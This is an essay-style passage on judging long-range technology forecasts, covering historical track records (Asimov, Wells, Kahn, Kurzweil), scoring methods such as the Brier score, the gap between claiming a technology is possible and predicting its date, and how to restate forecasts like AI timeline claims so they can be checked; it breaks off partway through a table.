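# Evaluating long-range technology predictions: track records and standards of evidence

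## What long-range technology predictions are and why they are hard to check

A long-range technology forecast is a prediction of what technology will do, or what people will do with it, ten or more years ahead. Scientists, novelists, think tanks and company heads have been publishing such forecasts for well over a century. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it refers to. Few people go back once the horizon has passed to check what came true, and those who do find it difficult.

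In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, an essay published in the New York Times after a visit to the 1964 fair, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that robots would exist fifty years later but would "neither be common nor very good in 2014". Gizmodo's *50 years ago, Isaac Asimov predicted what 2014 would look like* called this dead-on. But by 2014 carmakers had long used robot arms on their assembly lines and shops had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, so a reader who counts those could fairly say that robots were common, while one who pictures a robot housemaid, as Asimov did, would say they were not. The essay doesn't settle which reader is right, and "very good" is even harder to define.

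Some of the other forecasts in the essay are easier to judge. Asimov expected fission plants to supply well over half of humanity's power by 2014, which is clearly false. He also correctly predicted telephones with screens for reading documents. He put the world's population at 6.5 billion and that of the United States at 350 million. The true figures were about 7.3 billion and a little under 320 million, so he was roughly a tenth too low for the world and a tenth too high for the United States. Whether those forecasts count as correct depends on how much error one allows. The historian Peter Bowler, in *A History of the Future*, thinks that Asimov "did pretty well". Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports that about 44 percent of a larger set of Asimov's forecasts were correct, counting only those that could be settled. The two verdicts don't conflict,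 because nobody has defined how many forecasts must be correct to count as doing "pretty well".

### From Wells to AI timelines

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Origins of Futurism* traces the genre to H. G. Wells, who wanted serious thinkers to write soberly and factually about technical progress. In *Anticipations of the Reactions of Mechanical and Scientific Progress*, Wells (1901) offered an "imperfect and very hypothetical, but sincerely intended forecast" of the new century. He predicted that most people would travel in their own road vehicles and that only heavy freight would go by rail, and he mentioned the aeroplane only in a footnote. About a century later, Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, checked the book's dozens of predictions and, according to The Wilson Quarterly, found about 80 percent at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate". That score is surprisingly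 high for a book written before the Wright brothers flew, but it comes from one man's grading of one famous book.

After the Second World War, forecasting moved into institutions. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a think tank set up by the US Air Force, published a study using the Delphi method. It surveyed more than a hundred experts, according to Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* The organisers asked the experts how probable certain developments were and when to expect them, told them what the majority had answered, and invited them to revise their answers. The developments included mining on the moon, chemical control of ageing, and computers as the most significant form of intelligence. Helmer hoped for a science of prediction that would address social problems as confidently as physicists address problems in physics. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle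 for the World* (Andersson 2012) describes the method as using agreement among the experts in place of accuracy. This is a weakness because experts who have read the same journals can agree and still be wrong.

Herman Kahn, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, left to found the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and the sociologist Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, the best-known product of this period. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, credited the new field of futurism with a scientific approach and listed the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission among Hudson's clients. Graders have since judged a little under half of the book's forecasts correct. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired a commission on the year 2000 that included Kahn, was more skeptical of the field. He wrote in the *Daedalus* issue *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) that no reliable methods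 of forecasting existed, even for technology, and that people encouraged spectacular predictions to attract attention. He thought serious work meant laying out alternatives from which a society could choose.

Many futurists described several possible futures instead of predicting one. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell took up Kahn's scenarios in the late 1960s. These are plausible stories about different futures, which a company uses to rehearse its decisions. They may be very useful for that, and Rejeski and Olson credit them with preparing Shell for the oil embargo of 1973. But someone who describes four futures without predicting any of them cannot be wrong, and so leaves no track record. By about 1980, critics had turned against the forecasts that did make definite predictions. They asked, for instance, what had become of the leisure society that automation was supposed to bring.

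In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and graders rated the 2019 set poorly. AI researchers have been forecasting their own field since it began. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) mentions a poll at the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, and twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. Most of the earlier forecasts concerned machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed measure. A forecast about chess, where players have ratings, shows the value of having one. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, which is when it happened.

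"AI timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it is roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Company heads offer dates, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from volunteers. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote to the economist Tyler Cowen that he did not see how anyone could put the probability of "transformative AI" this century below about one in three (*Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Marginal Revolution, 2022). In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about timelines are mainly about the history of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. If they are right, how well people have foreseen such change in the past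 matters a good deal to these disputes.

### How to keep score

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of graded predictions that turned out correct. Most studies of old forecasts use it because it requires only a list of predictions and a verdict on each. But it rewards safe predictions, since a forecaster can score 100 percent by predicting only near-certain events, such as the sun rising.

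Predictions therefore need to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that anyone could have followed without special insight. Asimov's essay provides one by noting that the world had about 3 billion people and that the number was doubling every 40 years. Fifty years at that rate gives 3 × 2^(50/40), or about 7.1 billion. Asimov expected growth to slow and predicted 6.5 billion. The true figure was about 7.3 billion, so extending the trend would have been more accurate than his prediction.

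A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. If, say, one in ten technologies that companies promise within a decade arrives on time, then 10 percent is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next such promise will be kept, before considering what is special about it.

Hit rates also leave out confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if they claimed 90 percent. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the things they call 80 percent likely occur. Good calibration alone is easy to achieve, though, since anyone can be well calibrated on a long series of coin flips by saying 50 percent each time.

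The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the American weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. Asimov gave no probabilities, but suppose that he had attached these to three of his forecasts for 2014:

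| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unmanned ships have landed on Mars | 0.9 | Yes (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Underground suburban houses are fairly common | 0.7 | No (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Telephone screens can show documents | 0.6 | Yes (1) | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.66, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by assigning 50 percent to every prediction. The prediction about houses accounts for about three quarters of the total. If this hypothetical Asimov had given it a 30 percent chance, the score would have been about 0.09. Asimov wrote most of his predictions as certainties, and if we score them that way, the result is 0.33, worse than assigning 50 percent throughout, even though two of the three came true.

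Unlike hit rates, the Brier score gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. If you think an event has a 70 percent chance and say 0.7, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. If you say 1.0 instead, it is 0.3. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score can still mislead when events are rare. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster with no foresight can get a nearly perfect score of 0.01 by always saying zero.

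### Why old forecasts yield so little evidence

Researchers could in principle use these tools to score forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s and find out how far ahead people can predict, but this is hard to do. Luke Muehlhauser tried something similar for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. His report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), gives seven reasons for the difficulty.

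Long-range technology predictions are hard to check mainly because many are vaguely worded. Some are specific enough to check, such as a 1972 forecast that put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another from 1964 predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use by 1991. Readers could decide that this came true in quite different decades, depending on whether they take wide access to mean thousands, millions or billions of people.

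Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check for lack of data. One 1967 prediction was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. Government agencies stop collecting figures or change what they count, and this is more likely over a longer horizon.

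Most of the forecasters Muehlhauser looked at either didn't say how confident they were or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. This may be the worst of the gaps, because a patient grader can often find a fair reading of a vague sentence or a second-best data source, but nobody can recover a probability that the forecaster never stated. Graders therefore can't calculate calibration or Brier scores for most of the historical material and have to rely on the hit rate, despite its faults.

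Most long-range technology predictions also lack a baseline for comparison. Nobody polled ordinary educated people on the same questions at the time, and the questions seldom had a fixed set of answers from which one could work out how often a random guesser would be right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, did give his questions a fixed set of answers. If borders can expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser is right a third of the time, and one can compare the experts' accuracy with that rate.

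The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies had no evident plan for checking the results, and as far as he could tell, neither the forecasters nor their funders ever checked them. Forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, either. If people forecast carelessly because nobody would check, their poor results understate what careful people could do.

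The last two reasons concern what a reader can infer from a score. Studies that found one method did better than another were hardly ever randomised experiments, so the difference might be due to the people, the topics or luck. Old forecasts may also be unlike the ones a reader cares about today. Tetlock's early tournaments asked, for example, whether a country's defence spending would rise or fall as a share of its budget over ten years. Results on that kind of question may not apply to forecasts about a technology that does not exist yet. Also, when Tetlock published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

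Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of old long-range forecasts, which illustrates how easily grading can go wrong. The study treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in about a certain year. This method suits "people will land on Mars by 1990" but produces odd grades for many other kinds of statement, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

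All of this shows that the usual evidence is weak, both for the claim that long-range forecasts are bad and for the claim that they are good. Muehlhauser complains that people who think the future is foreseeable list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it isn't list a few that look silly. Rejeski and Olson, for instance, quote forecasts that prominent Americans made for the Chicago exposition of 1893: that well-to-do men would have telephones at home, that people would navigate the air, and that the whole world would be open to trade. All three came true, but a reader cannot tell how many of the other forecasts were wrong.

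Cowen objected to Karnofsky's arguments about AI by asking, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" He added that one must not simply pick those who are famous for having got some big things right. If a thousand people each guessed at five yes-or-no questions about the next fifty years, with even odds on every one, about thirty-one would get all five right by luck alone. A historian who studied only those thirty-one would conclude that the future is easy to predict. Wells's 60 percent is hard to interpret partly for this reason. Karnofsky responded to the challenge by paying for a study of writers famous for their fiction. He judged their record to be fine on the whole, but granted that others might look at the same predictions and disagree.

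These difficulties suggest an order of work for evaluating a forecast, such as a date for AGI. The reader first checks whether the speaker has made a forecast or only claimed that something is possible, then restates the forecast with a date and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it came true. The next step is to compare it with past predictions, which should be chosen without looking at their outcomes, graded fairly when they are vague, and scored against a simple method. Because long-range forecasts take so long to resolve, the reader can also ask whether accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy over twenty, and how AI forecasts made since 2020 have done so far. The reasoning behind the forecast and any model it relies on then need their own test. Finally, the reader decides how much evidence to require before acting and how to ensure that someone checks the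 forecast when the date arrives.

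## Separating what is possible from what is predicted

"Medicine can defeat ageing" is a possibility claim, with no date or probability. "Medicine will defeat ageing by 2032" is a dated forecast, which anyone can check in 2032. Writers about the future often argue that something is possible but leave readers expecting it to happen.

### From "nothing forbids it" to "only a matter of time"

The move from one to the other seems natural to anyone who thinks of progress as the realisation of possibilities. On this view the laws of physics settle what people can ever build, and the history of technology is the story of people getting round to it. For some technology X, the reasoning goes:

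1. No law of physics forbids X.
2. So X is possible, and people lack only the knowledge of how to make it.
3. Knowledge keeps growing.
4. So someone will make X sooner or later.
5. Only the date is open.

A well-known argument for step 2 comes from *The Beginning of Infinity* by David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford. Deutsch holds that, for any physical change one can describe, either the laws of nature forbid it or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge". The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes the start of his argument, which works by contradiction. If no law forbade some change, yet no technology could ever bring it about, whatever anyone knew, that impossibility would itself be a regularity in nature. Deutsch thinks every such regularity has a law behind it, so a law would forbid the change after all.

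People who repeat Deutsch's argument tend to leave out that it applies to changes "to be performed in a given time with given resources". Physics may well permit a cure for ageing and still rule out a cure by 2032 on the budget that medical research has. So the argument can't show that anyone will meet a particular deadline. It also assumes that people have the right knowledge, and Deutsch thinks nobody can foresee knowledge that does not exist yet. *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter by Deutsch, presents optimism as first of all a way of "explaining failure, not prophesying success". On this view, when people fail at something physics allows, it is because they did not know enough in time. Deutsch says that the Americans who expected the moon programme to succeed were not judging a probability, since success depended on unknown solutions to problems that nobody had met yet. The chapter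 comes closer to a forecast when it calls ageing a finite problem and says that the relevant knowledge is growing exponentially, but it gives no date.

Deutsch has separated possibility from prediction most clearly when writing about AI. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argued that AGI "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Deutsch also wrote there that the field had made no progress in sixty years. Few people would repeat that now that large language models exist, but the argument for possibility never depended on it. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, Deutsch argued in a talk that AGI is inevitable and that there is no sign of it being imminent. The claim that AGI is inevitable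 is stronger than the claim that it is possible, and it requires steps 3 and 4.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture". If scientific and technological effort does not "effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The idea is that general advances in instruments and understanding shrink the work remaining on even a neglected capability until a tiny effort is enough to obtain it.

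Bostrom limits the conjecture to basic capabilities, such as getting to orbit, rather than particular devices. It depends on research continuing. It could be false in two ways. A technology might be consistent with physics but so hard that people never manage it, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. Having a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it. Project Orion shows how the second way might look. From 1958 to 1965, American engineers worked on a spacecraft that would ride on a series of nuclear explosions. The physics was sound as far as anyone knows, but the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in space and the atmosphere was an obstacle, the funding ended, and nobody has built one. A believer in the conjecture can reasonably reply "not yet", or say that other rockets will supply the same capability, though people could still give the first reply in the year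 2300.

Bostrom also observes that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. For example, you may know a traveller's destination without knowing where they will be an hour into the journey. This is true, and it is probably why predicting that something will happen "eventually" feels safe. But someone planning a pension or a research budget needs to know about the nearer future.

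Step 1 is also weaker than it looks. "No law forbids X" often means only that nobody has found an obstacle, perhaps because nobody has worked out X in enough detail to find one. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticizes nanotechnology enthusiasts for confusing physical possibility (whatever does not contradict the laws of nature) with technical possibility (what humans can build). He borrows an example from the philosophy of mind, a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a table of all possible conversations. The machine exists as a mathematical object, but its table would need far more entries than there are atoms to write them on. Deutsch's condition about resources would also exclude that table, so his view is closer to Nordmann's than it sounds. Both require an estimate of the time and material X would take, which the five-step argument leaves out.

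### What waiting can show

Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no observation can refute a bare statement that something exists. Finding only black ravens, for example, doesn't refute the claim that there are white ones, because there may be some that no one has found. "Someone will build X", with no date, has the same form. Decades without X can't refute it, because someone could still build X later. Popper did allow that an accepted law can contradict such a statement. The conservation of energy amounts to a denial that perpetual motion machines exist, so physics can rule them out without anyone having to wait.

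Two people can agree that a technology will eventually be built and still differ widely about when. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone builds X for the first time, if no one has built it yet. X is then certain in the long run, but the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If the yearly chance is 0.2 percent, X is just as certain in the long run, but its chance of arriving within ten years is about 2 percent, roughly a ninth as large. Ten years without X would therefore be weak evidence for the lower rate.

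If you can't tell which of these rates is right and give them even odds, the chance of X within ten years is about 10 percent. If fifty years pass without X, Bayes' rule lowers your probability for the faster rate from 50 percent to 29 percent, and the chance of X in the next ten years falls to about 7 percent. X is still possible, but the expected wait is longer than it was. Someone who responds to each missed date by making the same forecast for ten years later ignores this evidence.

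The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons perform quantum computation, which would make brains much harder to copy than Ray Kurzweil supposed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil replied that if the tubes made each neuron a thousand times more complex, computers would reach the capacity of the brain about 9 years later. A factor of a million would mean a delay of 17 years, and a factor of a billion 24. Putting a number on an objection is a good habit, but these delays are so short only because Kurzweil assumes that computing power will grow faster than exponentially throughout. That assumption turns almost any obstacle into a delay of a decade or two, and a doubter might well dispute it.

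In the same essay, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". Beyond that point, which enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity, a person's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. The half-year figure was already generous. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 in the world as a whole, and much of the world increase came from poor countries catching up. Kurzweil has explained that the forecast referred to the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. By either measure, the gain was not close to a year per year by the 2011 deadline.

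By 2016, Kurzweil's predicted date was 2029. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that in an October 2025 lecture he put it at "roughly 2032". The date had moved by about 21 years in 24 years. It has not changed recently, and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026) also gives 2032, so this forecast may get a proper test.

Business Today also gives Kurzweil's estimate of the current gain in life expectancy, about five months for each year lived, which is nearly the same as the "almost a half a year" of 2001. The original forecast required the rate to more than double in ten years, but on Kurzweil's own figures it has not risen in twenty-five. Someone who looks only at the new date will miss this. Kurzweil may still be right about 2032 if AI speeds up medicine enough, but the 2001 argument was different because it relied on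 a trend in life expectancy that was supposedly already under way.

### Horizon bias and the missing "if"

Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) argue in *How to Think about Progress* that people keep accepting new dates because of "horizon bias", the tendency to think that whatever we can imagine technology doing is close at hand. They trace this bias to selective memory. Most people remember the moon landings and the eradication of smallpox, but few remember the promises that came to nothing, partly because schools teach the history of inventions and not the history of what people hoped for. They compare the public to gamblers tempted by a casino's mystery prizes, who dream of a Porsche, win a steak dinner, and hurry back for the next draw.

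Agar and colleagues' main example is cancer. In the early 1970s, they write, researchers had such faith in the new chemotherapies that they expected to defeat the disease within five years. Fifty years later those treatments had made "hardly a dent" in overall cancer mortality. This is a fair comparison with what the researchers promised, but too harsh as a verdict on cancer medicine. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, though a good part of that is due to people smoking less. Agar and colleagues usefully point out that chemotherapy was a success compared with what came before it but a failure compared with the forecast, and that people who remember only the treatments will count both the treatments and the forecast as successes.

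Agar and colleagues offer the horizon bias as a diagnosis and support it with examples they picked themselves, so it is open to Muehlhauser's complaint about hand-picked forecasts. Showing that people generally expect imagined technologies too soon would require a fair sample of past expectations, including cases where events exceeded them. Agar and colleagues mention some of these cases, such as plumbing, which did more for public health than its proponents hoped.

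Nordmann's criticism is about how arguments are built, so it doesn't need a sample of predictions. An if-and-then statement starts with something that may become possible and moves to a consequence that seems to demand attention now. By the second half of the sentence, an improbable development is treated as inevitable. Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Advocates drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts that the research will succeed in a relevant time as already complicit in the deaths, which leaves out the question of how likely the treatment is.

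In a later discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann describes people treating research programmes as "half-formed futures waiting to be realized". Nordmann thinks this makes people less attentive as well as less accurate. Policy makers who assumed that the newest science would decide how the world got its energy failed to notice fracking, an old idea already being put into practice. Nordmann does not object to preparing for surprises, and cites firefighters who train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station, since their preparations are based on things that have happened before in some form.

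Nordmann also objects that this style of argument shifts the burden of proof. Someone who warns about global warming must provide evidence that the trend is real. But Bostrom and a co-author suggested that much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement comes from an irrational attachment to the way things are, and Nordmann takes this to mean that people who decline to prepare for enhancement must now prove that they are not biased. Bostrom also wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", which Nordmann reads as sliding from "we can't be sure it is impossible" to "it is as likely as not".

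Here the criticism overreaches. Bostrom's sentence warns against giving human-level AI by 2050 a probability near zero, and does not say what the probability is. It has also aged well, as anybody who now planned for 2050 on the firm assumption that such AI would not exist would look reckless. The general point survives the bad example, though. "You can't rule it out" puts the probability somewhere above zero, and leaves all the work of saying where. (How much proof to require of each side before acting is a separate matter, which depends on the stakes.)

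Nordmann also criticised a forecast from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. According to its minutes, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. The participants thought communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thought they were wrongly applying Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to another field, and doubted that there was any trend to continue. The forecast failed, but in 2023 two Californian teams used implants to decode the attempted speech of paralysed people at 62 and 78 words a minute, close to half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's argument was flawed, but its forecast was roughly right and much closer to this result than Nordmann's dismissal was, although the result came late and is a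 long way from reading thoughts.

### Claiming feasibility and leaving out the date

The engineer Eric Drexler has defended a way of studying future technology that avoids many of these criticisms because it does not predict dates. Drexler calls the method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. An engineer using it picks a device that nobody can build yet but that can be analysed with established physics. The engineer then chooses a design with generous safety margins that is easy to calculate, without trying to find the best one, and works out the device's minimum performance. The result is a lower bound on what future technology could achieve. The method does not address how to get from today's tools to the device or who would pay for it, so it cannot predict when the device might exist.

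Other people can check a claim that a design is feasible straight away, by going over the calculations and looking for effects the designer forgot, rather than waiting thirty years for the outcome. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out from ordinary mechanics that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space. Sputnik went up 54 years later, a date nobody could have calculated from his equations. Bostrom admits that this method won't settle every question about feasibility, but calls it arguably the best one available.

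*Futurism's Track Record*, a post by Muehlhauser on the forum LessWrong, gives some support to the idea that futurists are good at judging what is possible. After tracking down many old predictions, his impression was that educated opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. Futurists did far better, as long as their predictions didn't grossly violate known physics. However, they were often too optimistic about timing, and showed little ability to foresee a technology's social effects or which workable inventions people would buy. He said this was not a systematic survey, and wished that someone would pay for one.

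Even a careful survey would face the difficulty Popper described. A futurist who says that X is feasible is proved right if someone builds it, but isn't proved wrong if nobody has built it yet. People who say that X is impossible can be proved wrong by events but hardly ever proved right. Believers will therefore have the better record on feasibility even if they are no wiser. Muehlhauser tried to handle undecided cases by looking at which way informed opinion was moving. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought AGI feasible, more did by 1980, and still more did when he was writing, which he took as a sign that the early believers were right. That helps a little, though opinion can also change with fashion. His finding about timing is more reliable because a prediction that gives a date can be proved wrong once the date passes.

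Both sides can cite Drexler's own subject, molecular nanotechnology, which is the proposal to manufacture things with tiny machines that put molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that the machines could not work because their fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that the designs had no such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines that every living cell already uses to build proteins to order. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the question and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might eventually be.

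Defenders and critics of Drexler's molecular machines are both right, because the defenders are talking about whether the machines are possible and the critics about whether they have been built. No one has found a law of physics that forbids the machines, and chemists have since won a Nobel Prize for building molecular motors. But forty years after *Engines of Creation*, there is still no general-purpose molecular factory.

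Problems arose when people attached dates to the idea. In 2007 Nordmann quoted the argument that if molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare for an age of global abundance. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, identifies the same slide from "if" to "then" in discussions of molecular nanotechnology. Kurzweil went further in his 2001 essay, where he "conservatively" expected nanobots able to scan a brain from the inside by around 2030. In the 2025 lecture he expected them in the 2030s. Unlike his date for life expectancy, this one has hardly moved, but it hasn't arrived yet. Drexler's calculations provide no support for it. Kurzweil based it on trends in the size and cost of electronic and mechanical parts, so judging the date requires judging those trends.

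### What imagining does to a probability

Possibility claims can also turn into expectations because people find an event more probable once they have pictured it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the election. In a second experiment, imagining a good season for a college football team also made people expect more success.

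Derek Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed many studies in which people who had to explain or imagine an outcome became more confident that it would happen. Koehler argued that people do this task by temporarily assuming the outcome is true. They then notice evidence that fits it and stop looking for alternatives, and some of this tendency remains after the task is over. The effect shrinks if they then have to consider a different outcome, and it can reverse if the outcome is hard to imagine. In a 1985 study by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students who imagined catching a disease with concrete symptoms, such as headaches and muscle pains, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. People may therefore overestimate the chances of a technology that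 is easy to picture, such as a flying car, and underestimate the chances of one that is hard to picture.

Adding detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, although it can never raise the actual probability, since B happens whenever A and B both happen. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professionals at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. They asked 115 analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work, to estimate the probability of one of two events in the following year. Some were asked about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the others about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with that suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, more than three times as high. Students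 made a similar mistake about a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. They put its probability at 2.2 percent, but at 3.1 percent when the flood was caused by an earthquake in California.

If a scenario says that an invasion leads to a break in diplomatic relations, the invasion explains the break and makes the story easier to believe. Long-range scenarios have many such links. If a story about 2050 has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance, however plausible it sounds.

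These experiments don't prove that experts on a technology overrate it. Carroll's volunteers were not political scientists. The analysts in Istanbul were professional forecasters, which makes their result more worrying, but probably few of them specialized in Soviet diplomacy, each saw only one version of the question, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. An engineer who has spent a decade on fusion reactors has more to go on than a mental picture, but may also have spent that decade picturing success, and the experiments don't show which matters more. They also show only that judgements changed, not whether they became less accurate. If Muehlhauser is right that educated people underrate what will become feasible, imagining success might make their judgements more accurate. Koehler's review suggests a simple precaution: anyone who has just read a detailed story about how X arrives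 by 2040 can write an equally detailed one in which it doesn't.

### Four questions

To turn a possibility claim into a forecast, someone has to say by when the thing will happen, at what cost, by whom and with what probability. Kurzweil's present claim about life extension has a date, "roughly 2032". He said at MIT that the gains will start with the people who are most diligent about their health. This is plausible, but it makes the forecast much harder to check, because the claim could be true of a few thousand careful people even if national statistics showed nothing unusual in 2032. MIT News and Business Today report no price for the treatments and no probability.

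The cost matters because many things are possible at a price nobody will pay, as the engineers on Project Orion found. It also matters who will do the work, because often no one has the job or several groups are competing for it, and that changes the odds a good deal. Of these, probability is the most completely missing from the five-step argument. A person could accept every step and still give escape velocity by 2032 a 1 percent chance, or a 40 percent chance.

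If the same prediction has failed before, it helps to ask why. Kurzweil could answer that biology was slower than expected to become a matter of computing, and that AI has now changed this. That would be a real answer that could be checked against the evidence. If the only answer is that progress took longer than planned, there is no reason to trust the new date more than the old one.

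## Restating a prediction so that it can be checked

A prediction can include a date and a price and still be too vague to settle easily. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product (meat grown from cells) for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear who had won, according to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. For instance, a members' club in Singapore had put cultured chicken on its menu in December 2020, but it was debatable whether a club is a restaurant and how often it must serve a dish to sell it "regularly". An arbiter had to decide the bet.

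### Six things to write down

Anyone who wants to rewrite a loose prediction so that others can check it should write down:

1. The event, in words with only one reading. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as a bad example. The driverless-car company might count as expanding when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these can be months apart.
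2. The measure and the threshold. "Regularly" could become "on at least four days a week for three months".
3. The date. Even "by 2025" is ambiguous, and Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a site where people bet play money, had to be retitled "by the end of 2025".
4. The probability, without which nobody can work out a Brier score.
5. The source that will decide, with a second one in reserve in case the first stops publishing.
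6. What happens in unclear cases. The forecast might count as false, or as void, or a named person might decide.

The usual check on a question's wording is the clairvoyance test, which the guide *'Operationalizable' questions* credits to Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because a clairvoyant who knew every future trade figure, warship and treaty would still have to ask what counts as decline.

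A question can pass this test and still be impossible to settle. A clairvoyant would know how many lines of code AI wrote worldwide last month, but nobody else does, so the forecast also needs a source for the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus aims for questions whose meaning everyone understands both before and after the outcome is known. Agreeing on the meaning beforehand is especially important, because people who choose it after seeing the outcome can often find one that suits them.

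### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a prediction about programming that people have argued over ever since. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", meaning a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

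News reports changed parts of Amodei's prediction. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90 percent of "all the code produced", but Amodei had not specified whether he meant all code. Entrepreneur reported that AI would write every line within a year, omitting his "may".

Here is one way to restate the 90 percent forecast:

| Part | What Amodei said | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI is writing the code | AI writes the code that Anthropic's staff merge into the company's shared code |
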